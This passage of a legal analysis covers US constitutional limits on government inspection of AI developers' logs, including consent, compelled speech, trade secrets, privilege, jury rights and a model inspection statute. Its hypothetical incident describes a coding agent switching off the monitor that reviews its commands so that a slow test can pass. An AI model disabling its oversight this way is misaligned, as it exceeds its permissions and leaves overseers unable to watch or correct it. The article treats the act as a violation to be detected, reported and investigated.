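Consent must come from someone with authority over the place or records. *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990) also allows police to rely on consent from someone who reasonably appears to have that authority. A developer's general counsel could probably consent to a review of its logs, but a receptionist could at most let officials into the lobby. A cloud provider generally could not consent for its customer if courts follow *Stoner v. California* (1964), which held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent can consent on a company's behalf by answering an agency's request for logs, so an agency should get a named officer's signature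 instead.

The scope of consent depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a driver who knew that police were looking for drugs let them search his car, and the Court held that they could open a paper bag on the floor. It thought that his consent would not have covered breaking into a locked briefcase. If a developer agrees to let an agency "investigate the October monitoring failure," officials could probably read the logs of the agent involved, but not the developer's research plans for its next model. A written list of systems, dates and permitted copies would prevent most disputes.

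A company can usually withdraw consent before a search ends, but withdrawal is less useful once officials have copied the data. In *Mason v. Pulliam* (1977), a taxpayer had voluntarily handed records to the Internal Revenue Service and then asked for them back. The Fifth Circuit required the agency to return the originals and any copies made after his request, but not earlier copies. A developer should therefore settle in advance what officials may copy and when they must delete the copies.

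Pressure can make consent invalid. Under *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), judges consider all the circumstances in deciding whether consent was voluntary, and officials need not tell people that they may refuse. But in *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), officers told a woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The Court held that she had not validly consented because she had only submitted to a claim of legal authority. An inspector who wrongly told a lab manager that the law required immediate entry would create the same problem. An inspector may usually say that the agency will apply for a warrant, if that is true and the agency has grounds for one.

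### Consent as the price of a benefit

A government might make consent to inspection a condition of something the developer wants. The best general precedent for this is *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which New York required welfare recipients to accept home visits from caseworkers. Barbara James refused the visits, offering to provide the information elsewhere, and lost her benefits. The Supreme Court ruled for the state, partly because her refusal brought no criminal penalty and the visits served the purpose of the aid. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits this approach by barring the government from using a benefit to get someone to give up a right it could not take away directly.

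A state could make consent to inspection a condition of a license to train frontier models. It could argue that nobody has to train these models and that a company that applies for a license knows the terms. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning about gun dealers in *Biswell*. The developer would reply that it cannot stay in business without the license, so its consent is not voluntary. Courts have taken that objection seriously, including in the Kansas kennel case. In *Anobile*, the racetrack case, the Second Circuit also refused to treat waivers in license applications as valid consent to search workers' dormitory rooms. A license condition would therefore add little to the agency's power.

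Inspection conditions work better in government contracts because a developer can turn down the contract and keep its other business. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), an engineer doing experimental work for the Navy had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts. The Supreme Court held that he had given up his privacy in business records related to the contract. It later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but judges have continued to cite the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits part of government purchasing. An agency buying a coding model could reasonably ask to see how the developer's internal agents had built and tested it.

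The developer's objection would be stronger if the inspection condition had little to do with what the government was buying. For example, a contract for office software is a poor reason to inspect an unreleased research model. If most federal agencies adopted the same broad clause, a developer that depended on government work could also argue that it no longer had a real choice about consenting.

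**Relief from export controls.** The government would argue that its wide power over exports lets it check a company's compliance before easing restrictions. For example, it could ask for access records showing that no unauthorized foreign national had used a model. Because this condition is clearly related to the controls, a court would probably uphold it if the company had time to consider the terms.

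Access to all usage logs would be much harder to defend. The "benefit" is the removal of a restriction the government itself imposed, and the June 2026 order left Anthropic almost no time to respond. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A company facing a worldwide shutdown might agree to almost any terms to end it. If officials then used its logs to investigate matters unrelated to exports, a court would have good reason to find the consent invalid.

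## Speech, trade secrets and other people's data

An inspection can satisfy the Fourth Amendment and still violate another right. A developer fighting an inspection law would probably also claim that it compels speech, takes trade secrets without payment and exposes the private messages of staff and customers. These objections are unlikely to defeat a whole statute, but any of them could lead a court to strike down a carelessly drafted provision.

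### Compelled reports

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. The test that is easiest for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they could still owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a state interest and not unduly burdensome. Other rules that compel commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to rules that compel noncommercial speech, and few laws survive it.

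On August 5, 2026, the Second Circuit held in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* that a New York City law on food delivery failed intermediate scrutiny. The law required delivery platforms to give restaurants, on request, each customer's full name, phone number, email address, delivery address and order. The city presumed that customers consented unless they opted out, and each opt-out covered only one order. The court held that *Zauderer* applies to facts about a company's own goods or services, such as the commissions it charges, not to facts about its customers. The city also had no evidence that its design worked better than asking customers to opt in or letting one opt-out cover later orders. The city objected that any alternative would produce less data, but the court answered that this is true of every less burdensome rule.

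The Second Circuit did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied or whether the city's interests were substantial, and the city had not disputed on appeal that the law regulated speech. The data also went to restaurants for marketing, not to a regulator looking for danger. Judge Michael Park, concurring, objected to the law as economic favoritism and contrasted it with disclosures that protect health or safety, which governments have long required. An AI inspection law would be easier to defend on this point because its purpose would be safety.

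The risk summaries that California, New York and Illinois require concern the developer's own models, so the main problem in *DoorDash* does not arise. *Zauderer* may still not apply, because a model that stays inside the company is not a service the company offers to anyone. No court appears to have settled this.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 involved laws more like the AI laws. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess the risk that children would see harmful content. The court held that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions about controversial speech. In *NetChoice*, it added that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A report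 on whether an agent switched off a monitor should therefore be safe, while a report on whether a model's answers are politically biased probably would not be. Summaries of catastrophic risk fall in between because they contain predictions, though technical ones. A drafter can reduce the constitutional risk by asking for measurements and events, and by letting developers describe their judgments in their own words.

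*Richards* offers little help here, because the gun-shop camera law did not regulate what anyone said.

### Research records

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train and run models, because people read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect model weights, which instruct a machine. AI research is probably protected too, though courts may give commercial research less protection than academic work. They expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce, but not to treat the model itself as a speaker.

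Their paper addresses limits on releasing models and publishing research. Such limits can be prior restraints, government bans on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. An inspection doesn't stop anyone from publishing, so the prior restraint doctrine should not apply unless the law also lets the agency delay or veto publication.

Mark and Scher's distinctions still help sort a usage log. An engineer's prompt exploring a new training method looks like protected speech, while a command that an agent runs without instructions to change its own permissions looks like conduct. The agency will usually need the commands more than the research ideas, and it can ask for them separately.

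The government can subpoena even protected research. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a professor who had been denied tenure alleged discrimination, and the university refused to give the EEOC its confidential peer reviews, arguing that disclosure would damage academic freedom. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, partly because the government was not trying to control what the university taught or said. A developer's claim to freedom of research would also fail, unless the developer could show that officials had singled it out because its researchers criticized them.

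Under *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), officials may search for material that the First Amendment protects, but they must follow warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude." An inspection warrant that covers research discussions should specify which ones and how they relate to the suspected violation.

### Demands that reveal associations

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed it in 2023 while investigating whether it had misled donors and clients, according to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*. The subpoena covered 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of many donors, according to Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*. The subpoena warned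 of contempt and other penalties.

First Choice sued in federal court under Section 1983, which lets people sue state officials for violating the Constitution. The lower courts dismissed the case because no court had yet ordered the group to hand anything over. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. A demand for donors' names can discourage people from supporting a group as soon as officials make it, and the harm lasts as long as the demand is outstanding. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) notes that the attorney general's later promise not to publish the names did not cure that harm.

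The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. "We are not asked to decide the merits," Justice Gorsuch wrote (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). The Court also did not hold that every business can challenge a subpoena directly in federal court. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stresses that the ruling rested on the freedom to associate and that its effect outside the First Amendment is still unclear.

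An ordinary demand for an agent's logs would not reveal who supports a cause, so *First Choice* should not affect it. The decision would matter if a state asked for every staff message about AI policy, or for the names of engineers who had signed a petition. The developer could then sue at once in federal court under Section 1983, even if the state's AI law required all objections to go to a state judge. Section 1983 does not generally cover federal officials, so a challenge to a federal agency's demand would need a different legal basis. Sidley thinks the decision's reasoning may also extend to demands for the names of a trade association's members or for its lobbying plans.

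On the merits, a court would probably look to *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the rule was not narrowly tailored to an important interest. The reports were supposed to be confidential, so a promise of secrecy does not by itself make an overbroad demand constitutional. A drafter should exclude records of political, religious and union activity and of contacts with journalists from inspection, unless a judge finds that a particular record is necessary.

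### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing it would permanently end its legal protection. AI companies rely heavily on trade secret law. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright probably does not cover model weights and that patents are available for only some AI inventions.

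The leading case on whether exposing a secret is a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment, is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their test data, which the agency could use when it considered competitors' products and could sometimes disclose to the public. The Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether the EPA had taken them depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted its data:

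- Before October 1972, the pesticide statute made no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal employees for unauthorized leaks, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it does not guarantee confidentiality to the companies that submit data.
- From then until Congress amended the statute in 1978, the law did promise secrecy for trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
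- After the amendment, companies knew how the EPA could use their data and accepted those terms in return for registration. That was not a taking.

An AI agency might decide not to promise secrecy. Musser suggests that this could give a government some protection if it later needs to publish information submitted for a license, but warns that some scholars would call it an unconstitutional condition. Under an inspection law, it would also lead developers to fight every demand and make the intrusion harder for judges to justify. In addition, a lab that has to open its logs is not handing them over voluntarily in exchange for a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit of the kind Monsanto received.

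In *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand by relative amount. The state could publish the lists whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health." According to Tobacco Control Laws' summary, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court reasoned that the health gains were speculative, the loss of the trade secrets was enormous, and permission to sell a legal product was not enough in return.

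According to Musser, the two judges in the majority gave different reasons for finding a taking. One thought publication destroyed the secret's entire value and was therefore automatically a taking. The other weighed the economic loss, the companies' reasonable expectations and the character of the state's action. *Reilly* is an uncertain guide because of that split, and the decision binds only courts in the First Circuit.

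In *Reilly* the threat was publication, and the tobacco companies already disclosed brand-specific lists in some cases when guaranteed confidentiality. If an inspector reads a developer's logs and keeps them confidential, the developer still has its secret, so a court would probably not find a taking. But an agency could accidentally pass the secret to a competitor, which can do as much damage as publishing it. For example, an inspector might join a rival lab, or the agency might see a clever monitoring method at one company and write it into a rule for all of them.

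High-level summaries carry less risk. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that these disclosures threatened any trade secret. The ruling, which xAI has appealed, favors quarterly risk summaries, but raw logs contain far more detail. Even a short public finding can help outsiders. Musser points out that a general description of how a developer collects data could help attackers plant harmful examples in it.

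### What a confidentiality clause must say

A bare promise to "protect confidential information" leaves an inspector, a newspaper and a rival's lawyers to argue about what it means. A usable clause might read:

> 1. The agency must keep confidential any nonpublic information it obtains under this Act that the developer reasonably identifies as a trade secret or private. A judge will decide disputes.
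> 2. Only employees whom the agency names in writing may read this information, and only to enforce this Act. They may not use it to benefit another developer, or work for one for two years after reading it.
> 3. Public-records laws do not apply to this information. Another agency or a court may receive it only for a purpose this Act allows, and under equivalent protection.
> 4. The agency may publish whether a developer complied, which safeguard failed and what danger resulted. It must first give the developer 30 days to ask a court to remove trade secrets, or 24 hours if the public faces immediate danger.
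> 5. The agency must encrypt its copies, record who opens them and destroy them 90 days after the matter ends. It must report any leak to the developer within 24 hours.
> 6. A person who knowingly discloses this information without authority commits a crime. A developer may claim compensation from the state for a loss that the agency's use or disclosure causes.

Paragraph 4 follows *Monsanto* by giving developers advance notice that the agency may publish its basic findings, so they cannot reasonably expect those findings to stay secret. The paragraph does not permit the agency to publish the underlying logs.

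A right to compensation protects companies and also makes the statute less likely to be struck down. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted a system in which pesticide companies first took disputes over payment to arbitration. Massachusetts had no compensation procedure, and Musser thinks that is why the First Circuit invalidated the whole law. To provide one, a state would have to waive its usual immunity from such claims. Emergencies and threats to public health may sometimes justify taking property without payment, but an agency should not rely on that argument when it sets its budget.

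### Staff and customers

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a company can object to a search of its own records but generally cannot defeat the search by citing an engineer's or a customer's privacy. A drafter should still protect these people, who may have claims of their own but no lawyer representing them.

Engineers usually agree that their employer may monitor its systems, which weakens their privacy claim against the government but does not always defeat it. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), state officials took union records from an office that a union official shared with colleagues. The Supreme Court let him challenge the search, even though he could not have kept his colleagues or superiors out of the office. An engineer who asked the company's model about an illness, or how to report a manager, would have a stronger claim than one who asked it to fix a bug. The agency should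 receive codes in place of names, and the developer should remove plainly personal sessions under a rule that a judge can enforce.

Customers' data can enter internal logs when, for example, an engineer pastes a customer's failed conversation into a coding model to find a fault, or an internal agent scans customer accounts for misuse. The customers are not under investigation and probably do not know that the log exists.

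### When the Stored Communications Act applies

The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what communications and cloud companies may disclose, protects these customers more directly than the Constitution does. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers companies that host chatbots, and that both prompts and answers are "contents" that officials need a warrant to obtain. Courts have long treated messages between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even with no human at the other end. A federal agent who obtained a warrant for one user's ChatGPT prompts also cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied standard wording. None of this is a ruling that the Act applies to chatbot companies.

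If the argument is right, an administrative warrant may not be enough to get customers' prompts. The Act requires a warrant issued under criminal procedure, which a civil AI agency ordinarily cannot obtain. The simplest safeguard is to have the developer remove customer content before handing over a log. If an agent attacked a customer's network, the agency can ask that customer for consent, which a victim would usually have good reason to give. A judge rejected a claim under the Act in *Wheely*, but that case involved trip records, which reveal much less than conversations.

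The Act probably does not stop an agency from demanding internal logs of the developer's own work prompts directly from the developer. The company is using its model, not carrying messages for the public, and businesses routinely produce employees' work email in response to subpoenas. Some courts have treated an employer's email system as a covered service, however, so an agency should ask the company to retrieve the records rather than seek access to staff accounts.

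### Lawyers and self-incrimination

After a serious incident, a developer's lawyers will probably interview the engineers involved. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), lawyers for a drug company had questioned its managers about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered the answers, but that the government could still ask the managers about the same facts. Likewise, an AI agency could not read a lawyer's interview with an engineer. It could obtain the log they discussed, because sending an existing log to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

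A developer should be able to withhold privileged entries if it lists the date, the people involved and the general subject of each. A judge can examine any entry the agency disputes. During a visit, inspectors who come across legal advice should stop reading and seal it.

Handing privileged material to an agency can also let private plaintiffs demand it later. Congress solved this problem for banks by letting them give such material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A federal AI law could copy that rule. A state law could too, but federal courts might not follow it.

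The rule that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination comes from *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). The Supreme Court reasoned that a state creates a corporation and may investigate whether it has abused its powers. But the Court found the subpoena in that case too broad, so a corporation can still object to an unreasonable demand. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court applied the rule to a man who owned all the shares in his companies and feared that their records would incriminate him. He had to produce the records, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had done so.

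Individual engineers keep their own privilege to refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them, even while the company hands over its logs. The agency can then ask the company for another employee who can explain the records without that risk.

| Objection | Strength | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A required report compels speech | Weak for facts about the developer's models; stronger for opinions on controversial subjects | Ask for events and measurements |
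| A demand for research records burdens speech | Usually weak; strong if officials are punishing criticism | Tie each record to a suspected violation, and do not restrict publication |
| A demand reveals political or other associations | Strong | Exclude these records unless a judge finds them necessary |
| An inspector sees trade secrets | Weak if the agency keeps them confidential | Limit readers, copies and uses |
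| The agency publishes secrets or helps a rival use them | Strong | Define publishable findings, give notice and provide compensation |
| Logs expose employees' private lives | Moderate | Replace names with codes and remove personal sessions |
| Logs contain customers' prompts | Strong if the Stored Communications Act applies | Remove the prompts, or get the customer's consent or the warrant the Act requires |
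| Logs contain legal advice | Strong for the advice; weak for the underlying facts | Let the developer withhold and list entries, with review by a judge |
| Company records would incriminate the company | None | No exemption for the company; respect employees' own right to refuse answers |

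## A model inspection statute and the challenge it would face

The hypothetical Act below shows how the separate inspection powers could fit together. Suppose Congress adds it to a licensing law that already requires monitoring whenever an AI agent can change production software. A real act would also need definitions and a confidentiality clause.

### The hypothetical Act

> 1. Logs. A licensed developer must keep usage logs and permission settings for its covered models for 18 months, in storage that prevents changes. Each midnight it must send the agency a digital fingerprint of that day's logs. This section does not let the agency read the logs.
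> 2. Reports. The developer must report monitor outages and permission changes every quarter, and any disabling of monitoring by an AI agent within 72 hours of discovering it.
> 3. Subpoenas. The agency may demand specified records relevant to a possible violation of this Act. The developer has 10 days to object in federal district court, which must rule within 14 days of the objection. The developer may withhold the disputed records until the court rules and sets a delivery date. If the developer ignores the demand, the agency may ask the court to order delivery.
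> 4. Preservation. Once it receives a demand, the developer must keep an unaltered copy of the demanded records until it complies or a court finally quashes the demand.
> 5. Warrants. A federal judge may authorize an inspection, without notice to the developer, on specific evidence of a violation or under a neutral inspection plan. The warrant must name the systems, the dates of the logs and the material inspectors may copy.
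> 6. Brief checks. Four to six times a year, on randomly drawn dates, inspectors may visit without a warrant to see whether monitoring is on and whether agents have only approved permissions. They may not force entry or read prompts or outputs.
> 7. Fallback. While a court order blocks section 6 for a developer, inspectors may make the same checks with that developer's consent or a warrant under section 5.
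> 8. Fines. The agency may propose a fine of up to $2 million a day for a violation of this Act, but not for withholding records before a court-set delivery date. The developer need not pay unless a court orders payment after a new trial on the facts and the law, with a jury if either side asks. Until then, the agency may not charge interest, penalize nonpayment or use the proposal against the developer in any other matter. The agency may bring the suit itself.
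> 9. Severability. If a court holds any section, or any use of it, invalid, the rest remains in force.

Sections 1 to 5 become steadily more intrusive, and a judge's role grows with them. Inspectors can see so little during the brief checks because no judge has to approve those checks.

### One incident, by day and hour

At 2:14 a.m. on Tuesday, May 2, 2028, a coding agent at an imaginary developer is trying to fix a failing test. The monitor that reviews its commands is slowing the test down, so the agent switches the monitor off, but the agent's usage log keeps running. An engineer notices the outage at 9:50 a.m. and turns the monitor back on. At midnight, the developer's system sends the agency the fingerprint of Tuesday's logs, as it does every night.

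The agency learns of the outage at 9:40 a.m. on Friday, May 5, when the developer files its incident report ten minutes before the deadline. The developer states in the report that the agent made only routine changes while the monitor was off. At 1 p.m. an agency engineer calls and asks for the logs. The developer's general counsel refuses, because the agent was working on an unreleased model.

At 4:30 p.m., the agency serves a subpoena for the agent's logs and permission history from April 25 to May 2. Officials cannot simply take the logs, because the monitor is running again and no emergency justifies entry. The brief checks are not enough, because inspectors cannot choose the dates or read prompts or outputs.

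The duty to preserve those records starts at the same moment, so the developer suspends automatic deletion and makes a protected copy. It has until May 15 to object, and could argue that the Act does not cover this model, that the agency does not need eight days of logs to investigate one night, or that some entries contain legal advice. It cannot insist on probable cause or withhold the logs on the ground that they would incriminate the company.

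At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, May 9, an employee tells the agency that coding agents can still edit the folder holding the protected copy. The nightly fingerprints would reveal an edit but could not restore the original. A warning might also prompt someone to change the folder, so the agency asks a judge for a warrant without telling the developer. The judge signs it at 3:15 p.m., and inspectors arrive at 4. They watch an employee duplicate the folder, then deliver the sealed duplicate to the court without reading it. The developer can ask the judge to quash the warrant and return the duplicate, for example by showing that the employee was wrong about the permissions.

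The developer objects to the subpoena on Thursday, May 11. It does not have to deliver anything while the objection is pending, and no fine builds up. On May 22 the judge rules that the Act covers the model and that eight days is a reasonable period. The developer may remove two entries of legal advice but must deliver the rest by 5 p.m. on Friday, May 26.

The developer delivers the logs for seven of the eight days on time. It holds back the April 28 log until 5 p.m. on Tuesday, May 30, after the agency has asked the judge to hold the developer in contempt. The log matches the fingerprint from April 28, so nobody has altered it since. It shows that the agent had also switched off the monitor for 40 minutes that day. If the developer knew about that outage, it broke the law by not reporting it.

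The agency received the last log 25 days after the incident report, but it lost no evidence. The agency proposes an $8 million fine for the four days the developer withheld the April 28 log after the court's deadline.

### Fines and the right to a jury

Whether the agency can collect that fine depends on the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in federal "Suits at common law" over more than $20. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) ruled that he had a right to a jury, mainly because the fine was meant to punish, and courts of law, which used juries, traditionally imposed such penalties.

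The decision threatened fines at many other agencies, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) showed how an agency can still assess them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had concluded that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect customers' location data. In 2024, without a jury, it assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. The companies paid and then challenged the orders in different appeals courts, where AT&T won and Verizon lost.

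On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court sided with the FCC, eight to one. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the orders had not required the companies to pay. The FCC could not seize their assets, charge interest, penalize them for not paying, or hold an unpaid order against them in its other proceedings. To collect, the government had to sue and prove its case to a jury, as if the FCC had never found any facts. The companies could dispute the law as well as the facts there. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its fines immediately by garnishing wages or taking money from tax refunds.

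AT&T and Verizon also argued that an official finding of guilt damages a company's reputation even if the company never pays the penalty. Roberts answered that a lawsuit or an indictment can do the same damage, and that nobody thinks a jury must approve those first. In August the Court denied Verizon's request for rehearing, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-567* (2026).

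The hypothetical Act copies each feature that saved the FCC's orders, but its agency must also word its notices carefully. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about what the Constitution requires, but he dissented because the FCC's orders had said payment "shall be made" within 30 days. He thought the companies had paid in good faith and deserved another chance to seek a jury trial. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether the orders had misled the companies and entitled them to a refund. An AI agency can avoid that dispute by calling its notice a "proposed fine" and stating on the first page that the developer need not pay unless a court orders it.

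The government might argue that it does not need a jury. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency impose workplace-safety fines without one because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. A duty to hand over AI logs also looks new. But in *Jarkesy* the Court read this exception to the jury right narrowly, and a drafter gains little by relying on it when the FCC's procedure is available.

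That procedure weakens the fine. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), an analysis of the decision, suggests that companies may become more willing to refuse payment and wait for a lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) warns that the suit may take years to come or never come. The FCC depends on the Justice Department to sue, and the department may have other priorities. The hypothetical Act therefore lets the agency bring its own case. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the federal energy regulator can already do this for certain hydropower violations if a company has not paid within 60 days.

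Contempt puts faster pressure on a developer. A judge who has ordered delivery can usually impose daily fines without a jury, because the developer can stop the fines by obeying. In the example, the developer delivered the missing log after the agency asked for contempt but before the agency had proposed any fine.

A state has more freedom because the Seventh Amendment does not apply to state courts or agencies. But most state constitutions protect jury trials in some form, so a drafter would need to check the state's law before allowing an agency to collect its own fines.

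### Why a later jury trial is not enough

An agency might think this protection makes the 10-day objection period unnecessary, because no developer would pay a fine before a full trial. Texas made a similar argument about a century-old law that required companies to let its attorney general inspect their records "immediately" on request. A company that refused could lose the right to do business in the state, and a manager who refused could spend up to 180 days in jail.

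In March 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton used this law to demand records from Spirit AeroSystems, which makes fuselages for Boeing 737s. Texas argued that the company would get its review when the state sued to impose a penalty. The Supreme Court has described the right as review before a company suffers *penalties* for refusing, which gave this argument some support.

Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025), Judge Stephen Higginson rejected Texas's argument that a company could get adequate review by refusing a demand and defending itself in the penalty case. A company that lost that case would be punished at once, with no chance to comply after learning that the demand was lawful. Review therefore has to be available before the company must choose between complying and refusing. Texas also argued that companies should have to put "skin in the game" to fight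 a demand, but Higginson found that incompatible with the Fourth Amendment.

An AI law that offered only a later jury trial would have the same flaw. A developer with a reasonable objection could refuse only by risking a fine for every day it waited, and it might not learn for years whether it owed one. The agency would not get the logs any sooner either. The subpoena hearing cannot replace the jury trial, because a judge conducts it alone. The Act therefore needs both a hearing on whether the agency may have the records and a jury trial on whether the developer must pay for breaking the law.

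### When and how a developer would sue

On the day the Act took effect, a developer could ask a federal court to declare the brief checks unconstitutional and forbid them. The developer would have to show a real threat of enforcement, which would be easy because the Act guarantees at least four visits a year. Challenging the subpoena power before receiving a subpoena would be harder, since the agency might never send one.

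Officials cannot necessarily prevent such a suit by promising leniency. Texas argued that Spirit could not challenge the word "immediately" because the company had received about three weeks to respond. In another case, however, the state had given a nonprofit one day and called even that "a matter of grace." According to Higginson, Spirit could sue because the attorney general could still withdraw the extra time and impose penalties.

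The developer would probably challenge the brief checks on their face. Under *Patel*, the government could not defend the checks on the ground that some developers would consent to them. The main questions, whether frontier developers are closely regulated and whether the checks pass the three-part test, would also be much the same for every developer. A win would end warrantless checks of the developer that sued, and other developers could rely on the ruling.

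A facial challenge to the subpoena power would probably fail, because the Act gives developers time to take their objections to a judge. The developer in the example would do better to argue that the particular demand covers too many days. Justice Scalia's dissent in *Patel* suggested that facial challenges can be a poor strategy under the Fourth Amendment, because reasonableness depends so much on the facts. Against the brief checks, a careful developer would bring both a facial challenge and a challenge to the particular check, and would submit evidence of what inspectors could learn from a screen of permission settings.

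Vague wording could make a facial challenge harder at first. The Supreme Court noted in *Patel* that such challenges are unlikely to succeed when a court cannot tell what a statute allows. But a drafter should not be vague on purpose, because a warrantless inspection power needs clear limits to pass the three-part test.

While the case was pending, the developer would ask for a preliminary injunction. The judge would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair, and how an order would affect the government and the public. The developer could argue that inspectors cannot forget what they have seen. The government would answer that inspectors see only a few settings, and that a disabled monitor could endanger other people.

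In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge's injunction should generally protect only the parties who sued. There are only about five frontier developers, so if one won an injunction, the others could quickly file their own cases. The fallback therefore applies to one developer at a time and takes effect as soon as a judge blocks the checks, even if appeals are pending.

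A plaintiff would challenge a state version of the statute under Section 1983. Under *First Choice*, the suit could start early in federal court if a demand discouraged people from associating with a group.

Spirit's lawsuit, filed in May 2024, shows that omitting one provision can lead a court to rule against an inspection statute. That October, Magistrate Judge Mark Lane said his decision against the statute "wasn't that hard" because the statute did not expressly allow review before a company handed over its records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas' 100-Plus Year Investigatory Tool Ruled Unconstitutional* (2024). The district court then permanently barred the attorney general from enforcing his demands against Spirit or sending it new ones.

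The statute survived because the Texas Supreme Court interpreted it generously, but a drafter cannot count on a court to supply a missing right to object. In *Paxton v. Annunciation House* (2025), the case about the nonprofit, the court held that nobody could reasonably read "immediately" literally and that companies could object under the state's ordinary court rules. The Fifth Circuit accepted that reading of state law four weeks later and lifted the order. By then Spirit had asked for more than $580,000 in legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spirit AeroSystems Wants Fees for Ending Texas Probing Tool* (2024).

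### What survives if a court strikes a clause

Courts generally try to sever, or remove, only the unconstitutional part of a statute. They ask whether the remaining parts can work on their own and whether the legislature would have wanted them without the invalid part. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an exception for calls about government debts from a ban on robocalls and left the ban in place. Whether part of a state statute can be severed is a question of state law.

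Severance would work well for the hypothetical Act. If a court struck down the brief checks, the developer would still have to keep logs and file reports, and the agency could still use subpoenas and warrants. Similarly, hotels still had to keep their guest registers after *Patel*.

A severability clause helps, but it cannot separate powers that a drafter has combined. Suppose one sentence required developers to "keep all usage logs and immediately provide them to the agency." A court could probably save the duty to keep the logs by striking the second half. It would be much less willing to add a 10-day objection period and a hearing, so the agency would lose its power to demand the logs.

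Congress has used a fallback clause successfully before. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give a role in ordering automatic budget cuts to an official it had the power to remove. The statute contained a backup procedure in case a court struck down the main one, and the Court let the backup take effect.

The developer would quote the Act's fallback as an admission that inspectors can do the same job with warrants, which would undercut the government's claim that warrantless checks are necessary. The government could reply that warrants would let a developer delay each visit by going to court. The fallback is still worth having, because a court might well refuse to treat developers as closely regulated.

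### Evidence from an unlawful search

Suppose the agency had obtained the April 28 log through a power that a court later struck down. In a criminal trial, the exclusionary rule often keeps out evidence from an unconstitutional search. Courts apply it much less often in civil cases. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the rule in deportation hearings after weighing how much exclusion would deter unlawful searches against the harm it would do to society.

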